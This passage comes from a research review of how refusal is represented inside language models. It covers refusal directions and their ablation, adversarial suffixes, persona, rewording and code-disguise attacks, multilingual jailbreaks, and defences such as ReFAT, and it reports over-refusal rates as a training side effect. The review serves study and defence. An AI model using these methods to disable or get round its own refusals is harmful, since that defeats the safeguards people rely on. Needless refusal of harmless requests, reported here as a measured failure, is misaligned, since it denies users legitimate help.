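The same model can produce concept cones. Five directions at right angles to each other can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with u. Every direction in the cone between them has at least that cosine, so adding any of them raises refusal. For a cone of N dimensions the minimum is 1/√N, so the weakest directions have less effect as N grows, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed. Suppressing several directions also removes more of the signal than suppressing one. The independent directions Wollschläger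 and colleagues report are harder to explain this way, because a direction at right angles to u would have no effect. But those directions are independent of the estimated refusal direction, which may not exactly match u.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, take a position between these views. In Llama 3 8B, they found one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones that strengthen or weaken it. The smaller directions represent features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories.

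### How many directions are needed?

One way to test whether refusal needs more than one dimension is to check whether adding a second or third direction gives control that the best single direction can't. Finding several effective directions isn't enough to show this. Winninger ran such a test on four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that reason before answering. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered with harmful content as more refusal directions were ablated.

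| Qwen3 parameters | No directions | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| 4 billion | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| 14 billion | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Suppressing the standard difference-of-means direction had even less effect on the 8-billion-parameter model, bringing the share to only 7%. Suppressing random directions had no effect except in the smallest model, so the additional directions seem to matter in the larger ones. Model size can't fully explain why a single direction had so little effect, because Arditi and colleagues found an effective one in a model with 72 billion parameters. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which doesn't reason before answering, suppressing the standard direction alone brought the share to 65%. Training a model to reason may therefore change how it represents refusal, but comparing two models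 can't establish this.

The additional directions also passed only half of the usual test. When Winninger added them to the 8-billion-parameter model, the second caused some refusals before the text turned into nonsense, and the other three had little or no effect. They may support refusal without being able to trigger it.

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) propose in *SOM Directions Are Better than One* that refusal occupies a curved region, or manifold, that several closely related directions describe better than one does. They fitted a self-organizing map, a grid of points that spreads out to cover a cloud of data, to the representations of harmful prompts. They then subtracted the average representation of harmless prompts from each of the map's 16 points to get 16 directions. With a single point, the method reduces to the standard difference of means.

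In all eight models, suppressing several of these directions had more effect than suppressing one, by 6 to 73 percentage points. But Piras and colleagues tried up to 512 combinations to find the most effective set, so part of the gain may come from the larger search. Results for single directions also vary between studies. Piras and colleagues measured a 0% success rate for Llama 2 7B, while Arditi and colleagues had reported 22.6%.

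Many of the directions from the map had high cosine similarity with each other, and Piras and colleagues argue that requiring right angles could discard meaningful ones. Right angles are also weak evidence of separate mechanisms. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) controlled refusal by rotating activations without using the refusal direction, and the activations moved far from it. The paper warns that this doesn't prove a single direction is insufficient, because two unrelated directions in 3,584 dimensions are nearly at right angles by default. It calls for a control experiment that forces the rotation towards the refusal direction and measures how much less effective the steering becomes.

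Whether a small cosine suggests that two directions are related depends on how many dimensions the model uses. If it uses 3,584 dimensions evenly, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. But Reblitz-Richardson found only 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models just before the reply, and in 15 dimensions the typical magnitude is about 0.26. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore suggest a relationship in 3,584 evenly used dimensions but not in 15.

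In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) test this explicitly. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the number of directions, t, beyond which adding more stops improving control. Each direction up to t should make the behaviour easier both to cause and to suppress, while further directions should make little difference. The replies must also stay coherent, since a model that produces nonsense hasn't stopped refusing in any useful sense.

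By this test, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in both models studied, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Different ways of estimating the direction gave different vectors with similar effects, which is consistent with many directions acting on a single control. The larger Qwen3 models would fail the same test, so whether refusal is one-dimensional probably depends on the model.

How well directions suppress refusals also depends on the kind of refusal. Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Even five directions couldn't reliably suppress these refusals. They had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Directions from ordinary safety refusals didn't help much either. This could mean that general refusal needs more than five dimensions, or that the method found the wrong directions.

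### Registering harm and declining

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless. The standard estimate of the refusal direction can't separate harmfulness from refusal because the two nearly always occur together in its prompts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

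Zhao and colleagues found that the model's hidden states clustered by harmfulness at the last token of the user's request. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that follow the request, they clustered by whether the model accepted or refused the request. Harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to other harmful requests at the first position, and closer to other accepted requests at the second. The difference between cluster means gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second.

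Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

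The first result is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of the request, because "Certainly" isn't a refusal. The second result is weaker evidence. A reader commenting on a forum post about the work, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The person who replied accepted that the refusal direction may simply elicit words associated with refusal. "No" is one of those words, so the model could have said it whether or not its assessment had changed.

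Other evidence supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its representation of harmfulness. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of closely matched requests, copying parts of OLMo-3's representation of one request into its representation of the other. Copying more of the moral content had an increasing effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what copying a single harm direction achieved alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, refusals depended on broader moral content.

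Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions were closely aligned around the twelfth of 32 layers and nearly at right angles in late layers. In those late layers, an attack can lower the reading along one direction without lowering the reading along the other. Chua and colleagues measured both readings in a late layer for prompts that had got past the model's refusal.

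| Type of attack | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a persona | high | low |
| Rewriting the request | low | high |
| Disguising the request as code | low | low |

An attack can suppress refusal even though the model still detects harm, or it can hide the harm so that the model is less likely to refuse. The model complied with the rewritten requests despite a high refusal reading, so that reading can wrongly predict a refusal. In the persona and rewriting attacks, the harm and refusal readings were both high once the model had begun to answer, but by then it was already complying.

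Arditi and colleagues saw the refusal reading fall in another kind of attack, which adds a meaningless string to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string lowered the reading to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. They contrast this with earlier work in which attack strings barely changed the representation of harmfulness. They studied only one attack string and one model.

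### Are few directions easier to override?

If refusal depends on a model's activation along a single direction, an attacker has only one value to lower. Reblitz-Richardson argues that such a narrow control is easy to remove, but leaves open whether refusal would be harder to remove if it drew on more of what the model represents. The number of directions may depend on training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links the concentration of refusal in one small model to training examples that begin with the same few words.

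Additional refusal directions could make a model harder or easier to attack, depending on how the model combines them. Suppose refusal uses three signals. If any one of them is enough to make the model refuse, an attacker must lower all three. But if the model refuses only when all three are high, the attacker needs to lower only one, and each extra signal adds another target. Qwen3 8B looks more like the first case, because its refusals weakened as Winninger suppressed more directions. The concept cones look more like the second, since suppressing one direction was often enough to prevent refusal.

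Refusal ablation alone can't show whether representation geometry predicts adversarial vulnerability. The number of directions an experimenter must suppress already measures how hard refusal is to remove, so using it to predict the success of ablation would be circular. Ablation also requires access to the model's internals, while most attackers can change only the prompt. However, prompts can affect some of the additional directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found text that weakened one of the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B, and it got past the model's refusal 36% of the time.

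A fair test would use each model's activations on ordinary prompts to measure how few directions represent refusal, then attack the model through its input. If refusal is easier to override when it is concentrated in fewer directions, these attacks should succeed more often against models with more concentrated refusal, even when the models refuse unaltered harmful requests equally well.

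## Predicting which prompts and languages escape refusal

Most of the evidence on predicting refusal comes from comparing prompts or languages within a single model. Researchers measure how strongly each request activates the refusal direction, or how far apart the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests are in each language. They then check which harmful requests the model fails to refuse.

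### Suffixes that work on many requests

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied attacks that add a meaningless string to the end of a harmful request. A suffix made for one request often works on others, and they investigated when this happens. They used four open models that are small or old by current standards: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. For each model they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 pairs per model. A language model judged the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

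Let r be the refusal direction, h the representation of a request alone and h′ its representation with the suffix. The study's three main measures are:

- alignment, h·r, which is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction by itself;
- push, h·r − h′·r, which is how far the suffix lowers that reading;
- orthogonal shift, ‖d − (d·r/‖r‖²)r‖ with d = h′ − h, which is how far the suffix moves the representation at right angles to r.

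If r is (1, 0) and a suffix moves a request from (4, 1) to (1, 5), the alignment is 4, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to relate these measures to success, modeling the logarithm of the odds of success as a weighted sum. They expressed each measure in standard deviations, so a weight of 1 means an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 2.7. They also gave each request and suffix its own baseline, because pairs that share a request or a suffix aren't independent. In the table, weights in brackets are not statistically significant.

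| Measure | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment alone | (0.31) | −1.54 | (0.08) | (0.07) |
| Push alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Alignment, all three included | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | (−0.18) |
| Push, all three included | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, all three included | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
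| Marginal R², all three included | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

With all three measures included, the push had the largest weight in every model except Vicuna. For a typical request and suffix on Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push raises the estimated chance of success from about 3% to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises it only from 0.14% to 0.41%. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and its weight was positive in two models and negative in the other two.

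Marginal R² is the share of variance that the measures and their interactions explain. Adding separate baselines for requests and suffixes raises the share to between 0.66 and 0.87. On Llama 3.2, most of the explained variance therefore comes from differences among individual requests and among individual suffixes that the three measures don't capture.

### Before and after the attack

Alignment is the only one of the three measures available before an attack, and by itself it was significant in only one of the four models. Computing the push requires running the attacked prompt through the model. A monitor could still use the push to stop the reply, but it can't be used to forecast which requests an attacker could get past the model's refusal.

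Alignment became significant in three models once the regression included the other measures, but this doesn't make it a better forecast. Alignment minus push equals h′·r, the refusal reading of the attacked prompt. Suppose two requests have alignments of 4 and 6, and a suffix pushes them down by 3 and 5, so both readings end at 1. If refusal depends only on the final reading, both requests are equally likely to succeed and alignment predicts nothing. But among requests with the same push, the one with the higher alignment ends up with the higher reading, so the model is more likely to refuse it. A regression that includes the push can therefore give alignment a large negative weight even when alignment has no value as a forecast.

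Vicuna, the only model where alignment was predictive by itself, answers some of the harmful requests without any suffix. The regression covered all 100 requests, so low alignment may partly have predicted which ones Vicuna would answer anyway. The null results are also inconclusive, because each model has 990,000 pairs but only 100 alignment values, one per request, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

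Similarity between requests was also a weak predictor of whether a suffix made for one request would work on another. Ball and colleagues found a positive relationship in every model, but similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variance when they measured it with the model's own representations, and less than 1% when they used a separate text encoder.

When suffixes made on Llama 3.2 were used against Qwen, alignment and push had weights of −1.26 and 1.34, with the same signs as for Qwen's own suffixes. When suffixes made on Qwen were used against Llama 3.2, no measure was significant, probably because almost none of the attacks succeeded.

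### Attacks that leave the refusal reading high

The push can only predict attacks that work by lowering the refusal reading. The reworded requests that Chua and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B escaped refusal even though their refusal reading was high. When plotted by harmfulness and refusal, they fell in a different region from persona prompts and requests disguised as code.

Positions on this plane vary between models. When Chua and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen 2.5 7B, requests disguised as code again looked like harmless ones. But persona prompts and reworded requests had moderate to high readings on both axes, whereas on Llama each type had been low on one axis. A separate layer-by-layer measurement gave reworded requests a negative harmfulness reading on both models, so their position on Qwen seems to depend on how one computes the reading.

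The plane also shows only successful attacks. Persona prompts could work because their refusal reading is low, or a low reading could be common to all persona prompts, including those the model refuses. Telling these explanations apart requires plotting failed attacks of the same type. Ball and colleagues included failed attacks, so their regressions can provide some evidence about success.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

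An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages, each fairly innocent by itself. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, ran three such automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They computed harmfulness directions from 100 pairs of harmful and benign goals on matching topics, then tested the directions on 100 goals chosen to be unlike the first set.

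Harmful conversations became easier to tell from benign ones as they went on, most clearly in the middle and late layers. The separation was generally weaker when the model was given only the latest message, or the whole conversation combined into one message. The attacks therefore don't seem to work by hiding the harm from the model. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the separation may grow because later messages state the harmful aim more openly.

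They also report that harmfulness stayed more separable than refusal, and that the two directions had only weak cosine similarity. Unusually, their refusal direction contrasts conversations in which the attack succeeded with those in which it failed, as judged by the final reply. They are therefore comparing how well the representations distinguish harmful conversations with how well they distinguish successful attacks. The second task is the one that matters for prediction, and the representations were less reliable for it. Even for the first task, separation was weakest in the early turns, when a warning would be most useful.

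Directions computed from different attacks had low to moderate cosine similarity, and each generally worked best on conversations from the attack it was computed from. A monitor based on one direction could therefore do worse against a new kind of attack. All these results are correlational, because Husieva and Alvarez didn't test whether changing the representations would change attack success.

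### Separation in 18 languages

Models often answer harmful requests in less common languages that they would refuse in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that refusal directions computed in different languages were nearly parallel, and that ablating the English direction suppressed refusal in the other languages too. They concluded that the gap isn't due to each language having its own refusal mechanism, and proposed that models are vulnerable in languages where their representations of harmful and harmless requests lie closer together.

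In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) examined this idea in 18 languages using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They wrote a harmless counterpart to each of 385 harmful requests by replacing the harmful phrase, then machine-translated both versions. They grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training text exists, from English and Chinese in Tier 1 to Yoruba and Guaraní in Tier 4.

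They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group, harmful or harmless, and b its average distance to those in the other group. The score is the average of

(b − a) / max(a, b).

The score is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. If a is 2 and b is 4, for example, it is 0.5.

Separation was high and stable in Tiers 1 and 2 but declined from Tier 3. In Guaraní it was near zero or negative at every layer of all three models. Attacks broadly succeeded more often where separation was lower. With plain translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in Tier 1 and more than 70% in Tiers 3 and 4, including 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba.

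Separation was much less useful for comparing models. Aya had the largest drop in separation between Tier 1 and Tier 4, but plain translation into Tier 4 languages succeeded about 35% of the time on Aya, compared with about 55% on Qwen and nearly 80% on Llama. Ifebi and colleagues don't report a correlation between separation and success across languages, so the strength of the relationship is unclear even within a model.

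Swahili was the clearest exception to the tiers. Ifebi and colleagues placed it in Tier 3 with Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, but attacks that translated prompts into Swahili succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen and 95% on Aya. This weakness was predicted by its separation but not by its tier, since its separation was much lower than that of the other Tier 3 languages in all three models.

However, the tier may have been wrong. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, which put Swahili in the lowest group. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 22.9% of harmful requests in Swahili, close to the group's average of 28.8%. Gemma 2 9B refused 86.2% of them, more than in any other language in the group. The risk from Swahili prompts therefore depends on the model.

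### Well separated but not refused

Wang and colleagues had already found a counterexample to the idea that separation predicts refusal. They reported silhouette scores for five languages, along with the share of harmful requests each model answered.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, separation | Llama 3.1 8B, answered | Gemma 2 9B, separation | Gemma 2 9B, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% | 0.306 | 0.4% |
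| German | 0.218 | 3.5% | 0.288 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% | 0.283 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% | 0.276 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% | 0.230 | 56.6% |

On Gemma, the five languages rank in the same order by separation as by refusal rate. On Llama, Yoruba has the second-best separation but by far the lowest refusal rate, and the relationship is almost reversed when English is excluded. Yoruba also has the second-best separation on Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered 74% of the harmful requests in Yoruba.

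Separation can fail in this way because it doesn't measure where the two groups lie relative to the model's refusal threshold. Suppose a model refuses when the reading along one direction exceeds 3. In English, harmful requests average 5 and harmless ones 1. In another language, they average 1 and −3, with the same spread. The separation is identical, but typical harmful requests now fall below the threshold.

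Aziz and colleagues found a shift of this kind. Across 23 languages, the three models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. They computed a single harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. The scores separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model rarely refused. AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average.

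Adding the direction to the model's activations restored refusal in many of these languages, though lower-resource languages required adding more of it. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't explain every failure. With Qwen in Amharic, a classifier based on these readings recognized 83.6% of harmful requests, but adding the direction for those requests still left 52.1% of all harmful requests unrefused.

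Ifebi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Tier 3, where linear classifiers trained on each language's activations had an AUC of at least 0.85. The activations therefore contained information about harm even when the model complied. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell towards 0.5 in late layers.

They attribute many failures to misalignment between languages. Their classifiers' directions for harmfulness were 40 to 65 degrees from the English ones in Tier 1 languages, depending on the model, and 85 to 90 degrees away in Tier 4. But unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a classifier that had learned mostly noise would also produce the Tier 4 angles. Many directions also fit a few hundred examples equally well. This may be why even Tier 1 languages looked misaligned, while the averages used by Wang and colleagues gave nearly parallel directions.

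### Does poor comprehension explain both?

A model that is very weak in a language would have trouble separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and it might also fail to refuse because it can't interpret the request. Separation and refusal would then both decline without one causing the other.

This is a serious concern for *Minionese*, which counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Its filter removes replies that are very short, garbled or in the wrong language, but not fluent replies that miss the point. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted such replies separately. It tested 16 models with human-checked prompts in English and six African languages, and labelled each reply as a refusal, a harmful answer or a deflection, which neither refuses nor does what the prompt asks.

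| Reply | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refusal | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflection | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Harmful answers rose by only 1.4 percentage points. Counting every non-refusal as a success, as *Minionese* does, would make the rise 15.4 points. The models tested are mostly newer and larger than those in *Minionese*, so the proportions may not apply there, but much of the apparent vulnerability in low-resource languages could be failed communication. Swahili, the outlier in *Minionese*, was the most stable of the African languages that Akinode and colleagues tested.

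The labels are also less reliable in these languages. The main automated judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80% of replies in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Errors of this size could weaken or distort any correlation between geometry and attack success.

Refusals of harmless requests also suggest poor comprehension. In data from Aziz and colleagues, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals depended little on whether a request was harmful. In Amharic it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. On a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would score about 25%, Qwen scored 26.9% in Swahili and 27.9% in Yoruba.

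However, that test may underestimate comprehension. In Swahili, Gemma scored only 28.9% on it but refused 86.2% of harmful requests and just 1.0% of harmless ones, so it must have understood enough to tell them apart.

Comprehension also can't explain every failure. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models that take spoken input, using requests that mix two languages. Mixing languages made the requests harder to understand, as the share of harmless requests that the models carried out fell from 70.9% to 55.7%. Misunderstanding alone should have lowered the attack success rate, because only relevant harmful answers counted as successes, but the rate rose from 16.39% to 20.92%.

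*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) also suggests that misunderstanding can protect a model. They found that translating a single request into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa or Zulu was ineffective against several commercial models. In longer conversations, poor translation limited how often attacks succeeded.

Poor comprehension is therefore a plausible common cause in the languages with the least training text, such as Guaraní, where even the representations barely separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It explains less where a model's activations still differ clearly between the two. However, a classifier can detect such a difference even if the model doesn't understand the request. In *Minionese*, each harmful request differs from its harmless counterpart only in a short phrase, so a classifier trained on that language could learn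 to recognize particular words. Aziz and colleagues avoided this problem by applying a direction from other languages, but their harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the direction may partly reflect differences in topic or style.

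## Training that changes the geometry of refusal

A model's activations along the refusal and harmfulness directions correlate with the success of some attacks. To test whether the geometry causes these failures, researchers can train a model to represent refusal differently and then attack it again. They also have to check how it answers harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would resist every attack.

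### How refusals begin

Chat models often begin their refusals with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets proposes that repeating these openings in training helps concentrate refusal in one direction, which makes refusal easier to suppress. The evidence comes from OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters.

The measure of concentration is the stable rank of a matrix M,

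stable rank = ‖M‖²_F / ‖M‖²₂.

The stable rank of a matrix is the total squared length of its rows divided by the largest part of that total that lies along any one direction. It is 1 if every row lies along the same line, and 6 if equally long rows are split evenly between six directions at right angles to each other.

Labunets applies this to the first tokens of the refusals in a training set. The matrix has a row for each refusal and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row contains a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. With N refusals, the total squared length is N, and the largest part along one direction is the number of refusals that share the commonest first token. The stable rank is therefore

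N / (count of the commonest first token) = 1 / (frequency of the commonest first token).

If 60 refusals all begin alike, the stable rank is 60/60 = 1. If they divide evenly between six openings, it is 60/10 = 6. If there are six openings but 40 of the refusals share one, it is only 60/40 = 1.5.

### From repeated openings to one direction

Write h for the model's final representation and w for a token's vector, whose dot product with h is the token's score. When training teaches the model to begin a reply with token r, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is

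g = Σ pₖwₖ − w_r,

where pₖ is the probability that the model currently gives to token k. Moving h against this gradient brings it closer to w_r and further from the tokens the model expected. If every refusal begins with the same token, every gradient contains the same w_r. Unless the model's predictions vary widely between prompts, the gradients then point in nearly the same direction and have a stable rank close to 1.

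This calculation covers only the last layer, and training changes h only indirectly, through the weights. Labunets therefore took one tiny training step on each of 60 prompts and recorded how the representations moved. On average, steps that taught a refusal moved them towards the refusal direction, while steps that taught a compliant answer or random English words moved them the opposite way. In a middle layer, the main axis of movement had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The movements had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, as did the differences between the representations of individual harmful prompts and the average for harmless prompts.

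These steps started from the finished model, which already refused harmful requests. Making it more likely to refuse would probably use whatever refusal direction it already had. The match is therefore consistent with the idea that similar steps created the direction, but doesn't prove it.

### Varying the openings

Labunets first kept the model fixed and varied, from one to 16, the number of response openings that 80 harmful prompts were meant to elicit. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings. It was about twice as high in a middle layer as in the last one, so the extra variety persisted as the gradients passed back through the network.

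In a second test on the unchanged model, Labunets chose sets of prompts whose paired refusals had between one and 16 different openings. Sets with more openings tended to have a higher stable rank in the model's representations, and refusal ablation tended to have a weaker effect. But prompts with more varied refusals may themselves be more varied, which could also make a single direction fit them less well.

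The third test avoids this problem by using the same prompts throughout. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions, paired them with refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each version. To compare the copies fairly, Labunets stopped training each one when it first refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more openings had higher stable ranks, and ablation removed fewer of their refusals. Over the course of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

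That is a difference of 22 refusals against 15 on 40 questions, which could be chance. The copies also needed different amounts of training to reach the 60% threshold. Stable rank can't be the only influence on how well ablation works. In OLMo's public checkpoints, ablation removed far fewer refusals just after supervised fine-tuning than at later stages, although the refusal direction and its stable rank hardly changed.

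Labunets tested only one small model, so although the choice of openings can affect how refusal is represented, the size of the effect is unknown for bigger models, other languages and models that have had the preference training that usually follows. Labunets also removed only one direction, and estimated it from the same prompts used in the test. If refusal is spread over several directions, removing all of them might still disable it.

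*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports a stronger effect from changing the whole refusal. After training on longer refusals with explanations, every model tested still refused more than 90% of harmful requests under ablation. The training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.5 to 1.3%. Ablation made these models less coherent, but not the original models. The paper interprets this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with other abilities. But longer refusals differ from short ones in many ways, so the result can't be attributed to their openings.

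### Repetition and needless refusals

Training on repetitive refusals may also make a model refuse too much. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that 4.8% of the two-word sequences in one set of safety replies were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures with different shares of safety examples. When the mixture had no safety examples, the model refused 63% of harmless but risky-sounding requests. It refused 84% when safety examples made up 40% of the data, and 97% when they made up all of it.

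Liu and colleagues link this rise to variance becoming concentrated in a few directions. However, the score they report alongside it measures how far one principal component has turned from its position in the model trained without safety data, not how concentrated the variance is. More safety examples also teach a model to refuse more, however its geometry changes. The rate of 63% without any safety examples needs another explanation.

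The intervention is better evidence. Adding a penalty on concentrated variance in the middle layers reduced needless refusals by more than 35 percentage points, while the model still rejected 98% of unsafe prompts. The penalty may have helped in another way, such as by limiting how much fine-tuning changed the model overall. Still, the result suggests that a less concentrated representation need not make a model refuse more.

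### Refusing without the refusal direction

Since most attackers can only write prompts, a defence needs testing against prompt attacks as well as ablation. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) tested their method, ReFAT, against both in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. ReFAT removes the refusal direction from the model's activations on some harmful requests while training it to refuse them, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction. This is a form of adversarial training that alters activations instead of pixels, which are what it alters for image classifiers.

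Training used 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Because the refusal direction shifts as the model learns, the method re-estimates it every four steps from 32 requests of each kind. Nothing is removed when the finished model runs.

The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same examples. The prompt-attack column averages results across four methods: meaningless suffixes, rewriting by another model, prompts evolved by a search algorithm, and human-written templates. The needless refusal rate is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model declined.

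| Model | Training | Prompt attacks succeed | Ablation succeeds | Needless refusals | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 16.6% | 53.3% | 2.8% | 65.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | ordinary | 16.5% | 50.8% | 3.6% | 65.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReFAT | 7.8% | 10.4% | 2.4% | 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 70.9% | 85.6% | 7.6% | 58.9 |
| Mistral 7B | ordinary | 41.6% | 70.0% | 11.6% | 58.2 |
| Mistral 7B | ReFAT | 18.4% | 21.1% | 11.6% | 58.2 |
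| Gemma 7B | none | 34.8% | 92.8% | 10.8% | 52.0 |
| Gemma 7B | ordinary | 26.5% | 44.2% | 11.6% | 52.4 |
| Gemma 7B | ReFAT | 9.2% | 18.8% | 11.3% | 52.4 |

Prompt attacks succeeded between a third and a half as often after ReFAT as after ordinary refusal training, with no increase in needless refusals or loss of general knowledge. The results may understate needless refusals, because the training data included 150 other examples from XSTest, the test used to measure them. ReFAT needs only about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning, while a rival method that keeps generating new attacks needs more than 2,500 times as many.

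Since both kinds of training used the same examples, suppressing the refusal direction must account for the difference. The reason it helps is less certain. Yu and colleagues argue that prompt attacks work by lowering the refusal reading, and that suppressing the direction imitates this. In all three models, successful attacks shifted representations against the refusal direction far more than against a random one. When they reset the reading to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks mostly failed. But adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, and resetting the reading is a similar change, so it might have blocked the attacks however they worked.

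The finding by Yu and colleagues also seems to conflict with that of Chua and colleagues, who saw rewritten requests succeed on Llama 3.1 8B despite a high refusal reading. The two groups may be measuring different things, because Yu and colleagues took their readings at the last token of the user's turn, near the position where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness represented, and rewriting lowers the harmfulness reading. The signal that ReFAT suppresses may therefore partly represent harmfulness.

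Other defences in the same comparison suggest that a model can resist many prompt attacks while its refusal still depends heavily on one direction. On Llama, Yu and colleagues tested one method that trains against altered token embeddings and another that trains against altered activations, neither of which targets the refusal direction. Prompt attacks succeeded about 9% of the time against both, close to the 7.8% for ReFAT, but ablation still succeeded 37% and 45% of the time. Labunets's ablation results are therefore limited evidence of how well models resist ordinary attackers.

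ReFAT's remaining failures suggest that its effectiveness depends on the choice of refusal direction. Some suffixes still worked by getting the model to switch to Italian or very colloquial English, and Yu and colleagues had estimated the direction from standard English instructions. They propose estimating it from more varied instructions.

### Following refusal through adversarial fine-tuning

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) is an alternative to ReFAT that requires more compute. It maintains a pool of attack prompts and keeps updating them against the model during training. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the behaviour and geometry of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model over 500 steps of R2D2 training. For comparison, they gave another copy the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning on conversations.

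They measured robustness with a fixed set of attacks replayed on every checkpoint and with new attacks made for each checkpoint. Three people also rated each checkpoint's answers to 60 harmless prompts.

| Training step | Replayed attacks succeed | New attacks succeed | Needless refusals | Fully helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15.0% |
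| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25.0% |

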